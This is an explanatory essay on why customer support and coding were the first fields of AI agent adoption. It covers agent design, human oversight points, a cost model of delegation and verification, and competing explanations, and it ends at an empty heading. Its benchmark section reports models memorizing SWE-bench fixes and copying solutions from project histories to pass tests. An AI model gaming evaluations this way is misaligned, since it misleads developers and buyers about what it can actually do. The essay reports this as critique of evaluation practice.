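# Customer support and software coding as the first fields of AI agent adoption

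## What AI agents are, and what they do in support and in software

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task on its own. It chooses a step, carries it out using other software, takes in the result, and continues until it finishes the task or hands it back to a person. Agents first came into wide commercial use in customer support and software development. In customer support, they reply to people who write in about orders, bills and faults, and they can change orders or send refunds themselves. In software development, they read, edit and test code.

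### From language model to agent

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that developers have trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. A good continuation of a question is an answer, and a good continuation of half a computer program is the other half. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar products of this type. A language model alone produces only text, so it can write "I have refunded your order" but cannot issue the refund.

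Tool calls close that gap. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the values it needs. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model's next step builds on it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the company Sierra's test of support agents, includes a typical tool that takes an order number, the item numbers and a payment method, and changes the order's status in the shop's database to "return requested". A short definition in common use, from the programmer Simon Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

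Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows, which also combine a model with tools but follow steps whose order a programmer has fixed in advance. In one of its examples of a workflow, a model sorts incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and ordinary code then sends each message down its own branch. In an agent, the model itself chooses the next step and the tool. Agents suit jobs where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more to run and their errors can build on one another. Anthropic, which earns money when customers run more model calls, nonetheless advises them to use the simplest design that works, even if that means no agent.

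An assistant suggests a reply, a line of code or an answer, and a person decides whether to use it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from its definition of agents because their models do not control how the work proceeds.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that no agreed definition exists, and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it act. A support bot that follows a mostly fixed script and issues a refund at the end meets that definition, though by Anthropic's earlier distinction it looks more like a workflow. Many support products combine features of both. Fin, an agent sold by the customer-service software firm Intercom, combines free conversation with if/else rules and short pieces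 of code that run the same way every time. Any count of how many firms "use agents" therefore depends on the definition.

Automation means handing a task over to AI, and augmentation means using AI to help a person who still does the task. In the first report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2025) sorted about a million conversations with Claude into these two categories. It counted a conversation as automation if the user delegated the whole task with little further exchange, or if outside feedback, such as an error message, steered the task to completion. Augmentation covered working on a draft back and forth, learning about a subject, and having Claude check one's own work. The labels describe only the conversation, so a request for a complete memo counts as automation even if the user later rewrites half of it on their own.

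Agents and automation are different things. When a programmer interrupts an agent every few minutes to redirect it, the agent is closer to augmenting the programmer's work than automating it. A telephone menu automates part of a receptionist's job without AI.

### A support request: the late parcel

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a parcel should have come a week ago, and asks for the money back.

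The agent first identifies the customer. The shop rules that Yao and colleagues wrote for their test require it to find the customer's account by e-mail address, or by name and postal code, even if the customer has already given an account number. It must also refuse any request about somebody else's account.

Next the agent reads the order record with one tool call. A sample record from the same test lists a water bottle and an office chair, a payment of $536.65, a delivery address, a tracking number and the status "processed".

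Then the agent applies the shop's refund rule, which largely determines the outcome. In the τ-bench shop, an agent may cancel only orders with the status "pending" and accept returns only on those with the status "delivered". A parcel that has left the warehouse but not arrived is neither, so the agent has to escalate the conversation to a human worker. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* describes a similar process for late parcels. The agent tells the customer the order's status, and if the parcel is lost or overdue, it writes an internal note before escalating. The note gives the order number, shipping company, expected date and latest tracking status, so the worker doesn't have to ask for them again.

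A shop can also let the agent handle the refund itself. The agent first calls a tool that checks eligibility. Fin's sellers recommend checking date limits, such as a 30-day return window, in code so that the language model does not do the arithmetic. If the customer qualifies, the agent says what it is about to do and waits for a clear yes, which the τ-bench rules require before any action that changes the database. It then calls the refund tool and tells the customer when to expect the money.

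People can step in at several points. In Intercom's sample procedure, the agent pays refunds of up to 500 immediately and pauses for larger ones. A worker then receives a note with the amount, the order and the customer's reason. The worker can approve or refuse the refund and let the agent carry on, or take over the conversation. If nobody responds within a set time, the conversation goes to the support team. OpenAI recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed several times, for example to understand what the customer wants, or when an action is costly or hard to reverse, such as a large refund.

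In both of those designs, the person waits for the agent to ask for help. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, supervises the agent on its marketplace Taobao more closely. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each chat the agent handles is assigned a human worker, who can watch it on a special screen and take over at any moment. One worker can watch only so much, so monitoring software also tracks the chats and escalates those at risk of failing, whether because the problem is beyond the agent or because the customer is getting angry.

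### A bug fix

In software, the request usually arrives as an issue, a written report that something in a program does not work. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of a very short repair. The issue mentions a fault in a particular file, which the agent opens and reads. A comparison in the code is wrong (as when a program uses "greater than" but needs "greater than or equal to"), and the agent edits that line. It then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should, and ends with a candidate fix.

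Few real bug reports point directly to the faulty code, so much of the work is finding the right lines among thousands of files. To help with this, *SWE-agent* (2024), an early research system, gave its model tools designed for searching, viewing and editing code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for the company's coding agent, gives the example of a programmer typing "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the files involved, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error output in its next attempt, and it can continue this way for dozens of tool calls without human input.

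Passing tests show only that the code does what the tests check. A person has to judge whether the change fits the rest of the system, usually in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base that others review before it is merged. The code-hosting company GitHub says that a developer can assign an issue to its agent, Copilot, which then plans the work, opens a pull request, writes the code, runs the tests and asks for a review. If the reviewer leaves comments, Copilot revises the code and asks again. When GitHub introduced the agent, it explained that a person must give approval before the project's automatic build and deployment steps run on the agent's code. In projects that require approvals before a merge, the approval of whoever gave the agent the task does not count toward the total, according to GitHub's documentation, so a second person has to review the code.

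A programmer can also step in earlier when the agent runs on their own machine. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and every command. In plan mode, it may explore and propose changes but not edit the source files. The programmer can stop the agent with a key press or type a correction while it works. They can also undo its edits, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. These copies do not cover remote systems, so a change to a live database cannot be undone this way.

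The programmer's role in this loop changed during 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default settings in February still required a person to approve each action. In current versions, a terminal session starts in an automatic mode, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the programmer. Users were already moving away from manual approval. In Anthropic's usage data, newcomers switched it off entirely in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though the interruption rate doesn't measure how carefully people watch the turns they don't interrupt.

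### What came before, and when agents arrived

Companies automated support long before they had AI agents. Older chatbots followed decision trees, in which the number of paths multiplies quickly. Fin's sellers give the example of a request that touches five systems, each of which can be in one of three states. That makes 243 possible paths, of which a scripted bot covers the main one and a handful of exceptions. The rest go to a person. The sellers have an interest in making scripted bots look inadequate, but their arithmetic is correct.

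Taobao introduced a chatbot, an AI assistant and then an AI agent in its customer support within a few years. The chatbot dealt with each customer first, looking up the order history and offering solutions from a fixed set of actions. Customers it could not help went to human workers, who followed standard operating procedures, written as decision trees for each kind of case, and could search a library of ready-made replies. In 2023 Alibaba added an assistant based on its Qwen language models. It proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the worker could send the text, edit it or ignore it (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026). Alibaba introduced the agent in May 2024, tested it with a randomly chosen group of workers in the second half of August and gave it to all workers on 1 September. During the trial, the agent could be used only for standardized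 chats, which made up less than 10% of the total, and it followed the same procedures as the human workers.

Before coding agents, programmers had code completion, in which an assistant suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and still has to run the tests and look for faults. Completion tools typically work from the open file, whereas an agent can search the whole project. SWE-agent appeared in May 2024 as a research system, and by that December Anthropic's own agent could resolve real GitHub issues in a standard benchmark. Finished products soon followed. By August 2025 GitHub was refining how its *Copilot coding agent* (2025) responds to reviewers, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

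The first serious agents in both fields date from 2024, and coding agents became everyday products during 2025. In December 2024, Anthropic named support and coding as the two most promising applications for agents, when there were few others to choose from. Why these two fields led is still in dispute. The nature of the tasks could explain it, and so could the people who built, bought and sold the agents. Sellers' figures for how well the agents perform in each field do not always match the results of field experiments. Both the reasons these fields led and the agents' performance in them affect how much one can infer about other office work from success with refunds and bug fixes.

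## The view that the tasks themselves explain the lead

One explanation for the lead of support and coding is that their tasks suit agents. A shop or software team can hand over a refund or a bug fix cheaply, quickly check the result and correct any mistakes. Anthropic made this case early, in a December 2024 guide by the engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, who drew on a year of work with dozens of teams building agents. In an appendix on the two fields, they wrote that agents add the most value on tasks that need both conversation and action, have clear criteria for success, provide feedback and leave room for human oversight. In support, a company can count how many problems the agent resolved, and in coding, automated tests show whether a solution works.

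Anthropic sells models that run both kinds of agent, and it compiled its list from customers who had already succeeded, so the list was bound to fit them. The list still has some value as a forecast, because coding agents became everyday products only in the following year. Kimberly Tan of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave a longer list with hindsight in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI* (2026). Together, the two accounts name seven features, and each works a little differently in the two fields.

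### Seven features of the work

Programmers can run a fix to see whether it works, and automated tests often do this in seconds or minutes. In support, the firm can record whether the customer's problem was solved or passed to a human worker. Several support companies charge only for successful resolutions, which Anthropic took as a sign of confidence in their agents. This pricing is possible because buyer and seller can agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a resolution, whereas marketing strategy would be hard to sell this way.

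Feedback during the work matters because small errors build up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and has no chance to correct itself completes twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Coding agents can correct themselves because error messages often include the file and line at fault. A support agent that finds no record under an order number can ask the customer to check it.

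Both jobs also take place almost entirely on computers. A program is a set of text files, and a shop keeps its orders, tracking numbers and refund rules in databases. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) offers some evidence that working on computers matters more for agent adoption than how routine the work is. The study used agent configurations on GitHub to build an index of adoption by occupation, and compared it with a well-known 2017 estimate of how likely computers were to take over each occupation. The two matched only weakly, with a coefficient of 0.33. Tire builders had a high risk in the older estimate and a low score for agent adoption, while management analysts had the reverse. GitHub data overrepresent people who work near software, so the index probably overstates adoption in those occupations.

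Tan points out that support teams handle many requests and lose workers quickly, so they write standard operating procedures to train new people fast. An agent can follow the same procedures. In coding, the specification is usually less detailed, perhaps a short bug report and the existing tests. The programming language supplies the strictest rules, because a program with a misplaced bracket will not run. Tan says most other office work takes longer, is less clearly defined and involves more people.

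Mistakes in both fields are often recoverable. Programmers keep a history of their code and can return to an earlier version, and a support agent can escalate to a person. A shop cannot easily recover a refund paid to the wrong person, but it can limit how much an agent may pay out. In Anthropic's later usage data, only a small share of agent actions were irreversible. ZenML's *building effective agents practical framework and design principles* summarizes an Anthropic talk that based the decision to use an agent partly on how serious errors would be and how easily they could be discovered. Firms can reduce the danger by letting the agent only read data or by having a person approve each action, but then the agent can do less on its own.

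Partial success also has value. A coding agent that finds the bug but writes a poor fix has still saved the programmer some searching. Tan argues that the worst case in support is that every conversation goes to a human, as it would have anyway. Other work leaves less room for error. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for business customers, advises against relying on a single agent when the first answer has to be perfect every time.

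A high volume of requests spreads out the cost of setting up a support agent. The firm first has to connect the agent to its order system, tidy up its own procedures and test the agent. If that costs $50,000 and the agent saves $1.64 per request, the firm recovers its money after about 30,000 requests. A large shop may receive that many in a few weeks, but a law firm may never do so. Coding agents need less setup because programmers use similar files, commands and testing tools, so one product can serve most of them.

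### Why checkable work helps twice

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. When checking is that much easier, an unreliable AI is acceptable because people can quickly discard its bad answers.

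In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered where people can check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect automation to depend on whether people can measure the work, rather than on the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. This explanation fits assistants better than agents, because an agent that works for an hour produces more than anyone can check in seconds. Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become the bottleneck as agents take on longer tasks.

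Checkable tasks are also easier to train for. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In a November 2025 passage quoted by Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that this requires being able to restart the task, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. A bug fix meets all three conditions, because the training software can restore the original files, run thousands of copies at once, and reward the attempts that pass the tests. In his review of 2025, which Willison also quoted, Karpathy called training against automatically verifiable rewards the major new stage in building language models. Coding agents became everyday products in the same year.

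Jason Wei predicts in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He argues that training AI on a task is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, when they can check a solution in seconds and check many at once, and when the check closely tracks real quality and can rank solutions from better to worse. His evidence is that AI has already solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. As he notes, though, a benchmark that was hard to check would never have become popular, so the sample is biased in favor of his prediction.

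Support gains less from this kind of training than coding does, because a developer cannot repeat the same conversation with a real customer a thousand times. Developers can use simulated customers instead. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the test compares the shop's database at the end with the correct result. This can check whether the agent changed the right order, but it takes judgment to tell whether the agent was polite or left the customer confused. Anthropic's 2026 guidance on evaluating agents uses deterministic tests for coding agents, whereas for conversational agents it combines a check of the final state with an assessment of the interaction. The training advantage may help explain why coding is so far ahead of support, with nearly ten times the adoption by Tan's estimate. It explains less of support's lead over other office work, which must rest more on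 written rules, volume and escalation.

### A simple cost model

The features can be turned into money. The model below is original to this text, and its dollar figures are illustrative guesses, not measurements. Suppose a person can do a job for a cost of h. An agent does it for a, and checking the agent's work costs v. The agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, somebody catches the error with probability q, and a person then does the job for h. If nobody catches the error, the firm suffers a loss of L. The expected cost of delegating is then

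a + v + (1 − p)[q·h + (1 − q)·L]

and delegation pays when this is less than h. Rearranging gives the lowest success rate at which delegation pays:

p = 1 − (h − a − v) / [q·h + (1 − q)·L]

| | Support ticket | Bug fix | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person doing the job (h) | $6 | $200 | $300 |
| Cost of the agent (a) | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| Cost of checking (v) | $0 | $40 | $200 |
| Agent's success rate (p) | 60% | 70% | 90% |
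| Chance of catching an error (q) | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $30 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of delegating | $4.36 | $117 | $329 |
| Break-even success rate | about 40% | about 35% | about 92% |

The agent fails on the ticket 40% of the time. A failure costs $8.40 on average, with $5.40 for the human's time on errors that are caught and $3.00 for errors that aren't. Failures therefore add an average of $3.36 to the agent's $1 cost.

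The contract agent is the most reliable of the three and the only one that loses money. A lawyer has to read most of a contract to check the agent's review, so even a perfect agent would save at most $95. The ticket and bug-fix agents pay for themselves even if they fail half the time. If the guesses are roughly right, agents could be profitable in support and coding while still quite unreliable, and this is the most persuasive reason to think that the nature of the tasks determined the order of adoption.

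The contract result depends heavily on the cost of checking. If it fell from $200 to below $171, delegation would pay. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which consists of tasks from 44 occupations, gives some idea of what checking costs in real office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task took an expert seven hours on average and that grading a comparison of finished work took over an hour. By that ratio, checking costs roughly a seventh as much as doing the job, far less than the two-thirds in the contract example. The paper also found that an expert could save time and money by trying the model a few times, reviewing each result and doing the job personally if none was good enough.

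The quick checks in GDPval count against the idea that checking held back other office work. However, graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a quick check often gives an uncertain answer. The graders also only had to say which piece of work was better, while a lawyer who signs off on a contract has to answer for it later and will probably read it more slowly.

The model omits several costs, such as customers' annoyance when an agent fails. If each failed conversation did $4.10 of damage to the shop's relationship with the customer, the saving on tickets would disappear. For software, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends that managers budget for test infrastructure, security, rework and incidents as well as the reviewer's time.

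The calculation also leaves out human error, and including it favors agents. If lawyers who review contracts unaided make an uncaught $5,000 mistake in one contract out of every 100, their true cost per contract is $350, not $300, and delegation would be cheaper at $333. The two options would cost the same if lawyers made such a mistake in around one contract in 160.

The model also treats checking as a fixed amount of work, when in practice the checker decides how much to do. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, studied this choice using a model with nearly the same terms. In their model, more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and workers choose the effort that suits them. Because a worker may lose less from a mistake than the employer does, a rational worker may delegate and barely check, and the employer can end up worse off than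 before AI. Small differences in how well people check can also determine whether they do all the work themselves or delegate all of it.

In the bug-fix example, suppose the reviewer approves the change without reading it, and the tests alone catch half of the errors. The reviewer saves $40 of effort, but the firm's expected cost rises from $117 to $185. Delegation still saves the firm a little money, so it may not notice the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the temptation similarly, noting that reading every changed branch of the code and running the relevant tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve".

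### Several steps, one check

Most jobs are sequences of steps, but the cost model treats each job as a single unit. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the steps affects how much AI can save. In the paper's model, a worker can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result, trying again until it succeeds. A firm can also give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have the worker check only the last one. This requires fewer checks, but the chain succeeds only if every step does.

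In one example, a worker doing a job by hand would spend 25 units of time on a long step, 6 on a step that is hard for AI and 8 on one that is easy for AI. AI succeeds at these steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking one attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units respectively. If each step is considered separately, the worker should keep the long step, because checking it takes as long as doing it, and the hard step, because AI usually fails at it. Giving AI only the easy step brings the total to 35.4 units. If AI instead does all three steps in a row and the worker checks only the last, the job takes 15.6 units. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time, so the worker needs about four attempts, each taking 4 units to check.

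The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

The bug fix and the refund request described earlier look much like chains. A reviewer checks the agent's code at the end, and every step of a refund happens in the shop's computer systems. Many office jobs are more broken up, with a phone call or a meeting between the parts a computer can do. Demirer and colleagues did not study support and coding separately, so applying their work to these two fields is an inference.

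Their evidence comes from Claude conversations matched to a list of the tasks in each US occupation. AI-performed tasks appeared next to each other more often than chance would produce, though the runs averaged only 1.45 tasks. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighboring task was, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between types of occupation or work. This difference is sizable given that AI performed only 13% of the tasks overall. A third prediction, that work with scattered AI-suited steps would use less AI, held for 525 business processes whose order practitioners had documented, but not clearly for 872 occupations whose task order came from a language model. The researchers describe all these results as associations rather than causal effects.

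The model may also help explain the timing. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI when its quality is low. At medium quality, AI does the easy step and the worker checks it. The firm hands over both steps at once only when quality passes a threshold. Programmers followed a similar path from code completion to agents. The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. This matters for code because a reviewer usually has more to read when an agent has done more. Under the model, chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra reading takes less time than doing the extra step by hand.

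### Tests and customers

Coding and support differ most in how people discover mistakes. A programmer can run tests before a change reaches any user, and rerunning them takes almost no effort. Tests miss problems their writers did not anticipate, but they check just as thoroughly on every run.

In support, customers do much of the checking for free, which is why the ticket example sets the firm's cost of checking at zero. They check only after the agent has acted, and they complain when it wrongly refuses a refund but have little reason to complain when it wrongly grants one. Some customers give up without complaining, and the firm's records may not distinguish them from satisfied customers.

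The ticket example assumes that somebody catches 90% of errors. Below about 73%, delegation would cost more than a human worker, even with the same 60% success rate. Measuring success in support depends partly on customers reporting errors, which qualifies Anthropic's point that firms can measure it clearly.

### Hard cases for the view

Many programs have few tests or none. Wei notes that for some data-processing programs, checking someone else's code by reading it takes as long as writing it. In the bug-fix example, suppose checking without tests costs $150 and catches only 70% of errors. Delegating the fix then costs $287, compared with $200 for a programmer working alone. The agent would need to succeed about 90% of the time to break even. If the tasks themselves explain the lead, we would expect teams to use agents much less on untested code.

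Some teams seem to use coding agents even when they cannot fully check the output. An MIT Sloan article on the work of Catalini and colleagues reports that AI systems now produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Some coding agents probably work in that zone already. In those cases, the agents' low cost and speed can explain why teams use them, but ease of checking cannot.

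The argument is weaker for support when customers are angry or distressed. Tan writes that customers do not care who is on the other end, because support is transactional. That is true of someone who wants a tracking number, but less so of someone whose wedding dress has not arrived. If the agent's success rate on such complaints is 40% instead of 60%, and a mishandled one costs the shop $100 in lost business, delegation costs $10.24, compared with $6 for a human. The shop can avoid most of this loss if the agent recognizes these cases early and escalates them, as Alibaba's monitoring software tries to do. Support suits agents partly because firms can separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

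Some easily checked work has not led the adoption of AI agents. Karpathy lists mathematics beside code among the tasks where verifiable results have brought rapid progress, but mathematics is not among the main business uses that Tan identifies. This is probably because few firms have thousands of mathematical problems a day to pay for. Accounting has the volume, and parts of it are easy to check, since accounts have to balance. Tan reports that model performance on accounting and auditing tasks in GDPval rose by nearly 20% in four months, but that fields with strong scores have not all seen the same growth in sales. Her explanation is that many industries deal with the physical world, depend on personal relationships, involve many people, face regulation, or lack results that anyone can verify.

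That answer is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to disprove. With seven features and several obstacles to choose from, a proponent can nearly always find one that explains why a field fell behind. Legal work, for example, is expensive to check, and models scored below human experts on it, yet Tan counts law among the industries quickest to adopt AI. The task view can explain this too, because lawyers mostly used AI as an assistant and kept the final decision, while the cost model covers only full delegation. An explanation that fits both the fields that led and those that lagged needs to make predictions in advance before it deserves much confidence.

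The view also doesn't fully explain why adoption of the same product differs between groups of users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) agree that software is comparatively easy to verify. But they found that almost all active OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, compared with 17.3% of users in other organizations and fewer than 1% of individuals. They argue that adoption would be more similar across groups if it depended only on what the model could do. Part of the gap must come from differences in the work, because many individual ChatGPT users never write code, but access to files, managers' expectations and users' skills seem to matter as well.

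Karpathy has qualified his own argument in a similar way. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said in a 2026 talk that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". A model does well on the tasks its developer trained it on and may struggle with others, even if they are easy to check. He still expects verifiability to set the order in which AI automates work. But AI companies choose which checkable tasks to train on, and Tan writes that every lab is clearly focused on code.

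## The view that users, data and sellers explain the lead

Coding and customer support may lead more because of their users, data and sellers than because of the tasks themselves. Programmers built coding agents for their own use, could adopt them without asking many people, and already kept their work where an agent could reach it. AI companies also chose to train their models for code. Many firms had already outsourced customer support, so they could replace a contractor with an agent without changing much internally. If this is right, other office work may suit agents equally well, and it lags because firms haven't yet connected its records to agents or trained its workers to use them.

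Many who argue this way have money at stake. Tan's revenue figures cover only independent start-ups, the kind her firm invests in, and leave out Claude Code and Codex. SaaStr, which publishes advice for founders of software companies, runs its own AI sales agents, so it has a reason to believe that sales will come next. Anthropic sells the coding agent whose users it studies. Their figures deserve more suspicion than their reasoning, because readers can check the reasoning.

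### Programmers as builders and first users

Programmers who want a better tool can build it themselves, whereas an accountant would first have to find a programmer. In early 2024 the Brazilian software company Zup had a coding assistant that answered questions and suggested code but could not edit files or run commands. Turning it into an agent would have required large changes to several parts of the product, and the development plan had no room for them. According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), the company instead built a small command-line agent outside the product's code base to avoid waiting for the product's next release.

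Developers of a coding agent can try it on their own bugs the same afternoon and notice when it edits the wrong file, while developers of an insurance claims agent have to ask a claims handler whether it did well.

Coding agents also take little coordination to adopt. Tan describes coding as more solitary than most office work, so engineers can pick the tool they like best without much bureaucracy. Their colleagues review the resulting pull request, as they would have anyway. A salesperson's agent needs approval to access a customer database that the whole department shares. Tan adds that engineers are expensive and hard to hire, so employers gladly pay for anything that makes them faster. Companies a16z has invested in told her that their best engineers had become 10 to 20 times as productive, but she gives no measurements to support this.

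Tan's own data can't show how much the freedom to choose mattered. She counts a large company as an adopter only if it signed a top-down contract, completed a trial and put the product into use, so every company in her count had management's approval. Her argument rests on programmers who quietly install agents themselves, and the count leaves them out.

### Everything in one repository

Software teams keep a project's files and their history in a repository. SaaStr argues that the repository gives an agent nearly everything it needs from the start, with no integration project and no committee to decide who may see which data. A useful sales agent would need the customer database, e-mail, calendars, call recordings and records of how customers use the product. These sit in separate systems, and some of what matters has never been written down. A finance agent would also need bank data, unpaid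 bills, staffing plans and contract terms, and its mistakes may break the law.

SaaStr therefore attributes the low share of agent activity in sales and finance to unconnected data rather than weak models. It points to insurance, where the share of firms with full AI adoption rose from 8% to 34% in a year, and to its own sales agent, which booked a $100,000 deal without human help, though a single deal is only anecdotal evidence. SaaStr also cites high returns among sales teams that use AI, but that group excludes teams that tried it and gave up.

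A company's repository may hold less of the information an agent needs than SaaStr suggests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private code bases, including work on billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. Eight combinations of model and harness made 80 attempts each. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 31 (38.8%). Specific Labs stresses that every company has its own rules and ways of writing code, which an agent has to work out. But ten tasks is a small sample, and the agents may have scored low because the tasks were hard, not because the code lacked information.

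### The laboratories and SWE-bench

AI companies had commercial as well as technical reasons to target code. Programmers had published an enormous amount of it online, so the companies had plenty to train on, and Tan points out that better coding tools make it easier to build every other kind of software. The companies also needed to show buyers that their models were ahead, and for several years they could use SWE-bench to do so.

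SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the pull requests that fixed them. A model receives an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do. Some of these tasks were unfair, because the description was vague or the tests accepted only one of several correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

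Laboratories regularly reported their SWE-bench Verified scores when they released a model. OpenAI stopped in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers checked 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest fair score would be around 84%, and the best models had almost reached it.

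Some models had also been trained on the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were too lenient or because it had memorized the answers. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The testing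 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The companies still compete on coding scores, but with less agreement on what the scores mean. In September 2026, published results suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie (2026) doubted that ranking in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* because companies disclose little about the harness, prompts and tools behind their results.

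This history fits the view that laboratories pushed coding ahead by competing over it. But SWE-bench was possible only because programmers had already written tests that could mark the answers automatically. GDPval has no such tests and relies on experts and trained reviewers, which OpenAI calls resource-intensive. Laboratories chose code partly because it was easy to check, so their choice depended partly on features of the task.

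### Support as work that firms had already handed over

Tan writes that companies often outsource support to offshore firms because they find it tedious and complicated to manage. Such a company already measures its contractor by the number of tickets answered, the share resolved and customer satisfaction. It can give an AI agent one kind of request, compare the agent's figures with the contractor's, and move more work to the agent when the contract comes up for renewal. It doesn't have to redesign jobs in its own departments or dismiss its own staff.

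Recent interviews offer some support for this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account on a Chinese business site, nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer support and legal services, while only two had laid people off after automating their jobs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that offshore contractors were particularly affected. Legal work is expensive to check, so its inclusion suggests that an existing outside contract can make a field easier to hand over even when its tasks are a poor fit. However, nine firms across three kinds of work are thin evidence for that, and Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy.

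But call-center employment has grown in the Philippines, where many of these contractors work. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that it rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, believes that AI makes each call cheaper and that companies respond by buying more calls.

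Low wages may explain part of it too. Rogelberg gives monthly pay of about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino call-center workers, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States. In the earlier cost model, a ticket cost $6 with a human and $4.36 with an agent. If an offshore worker handles it for $2 and the other guesses stay the same, a ticket costs $2.92 with an agent, so switching loses money. Switching saves money only if the human costs more than about $3.44 per ticket. Outsourcing makes the switch easier to organize but reduces the saving. The Philippine figures also end in 2025, about a year after the first serious support agents appeared, so they don't cover the contract renewals of 2026.

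The outsourcing argument also overlaps with the task view. Companies tend to outsource work that they can describe in written rules and count in units, and both features also help an agent do the work. Outsourcing alone cannot explain the lead, since many firms outsource their bookkeeping, which was not among the first fields to adopt agents.

### Whether people without coding experience can direct an agent

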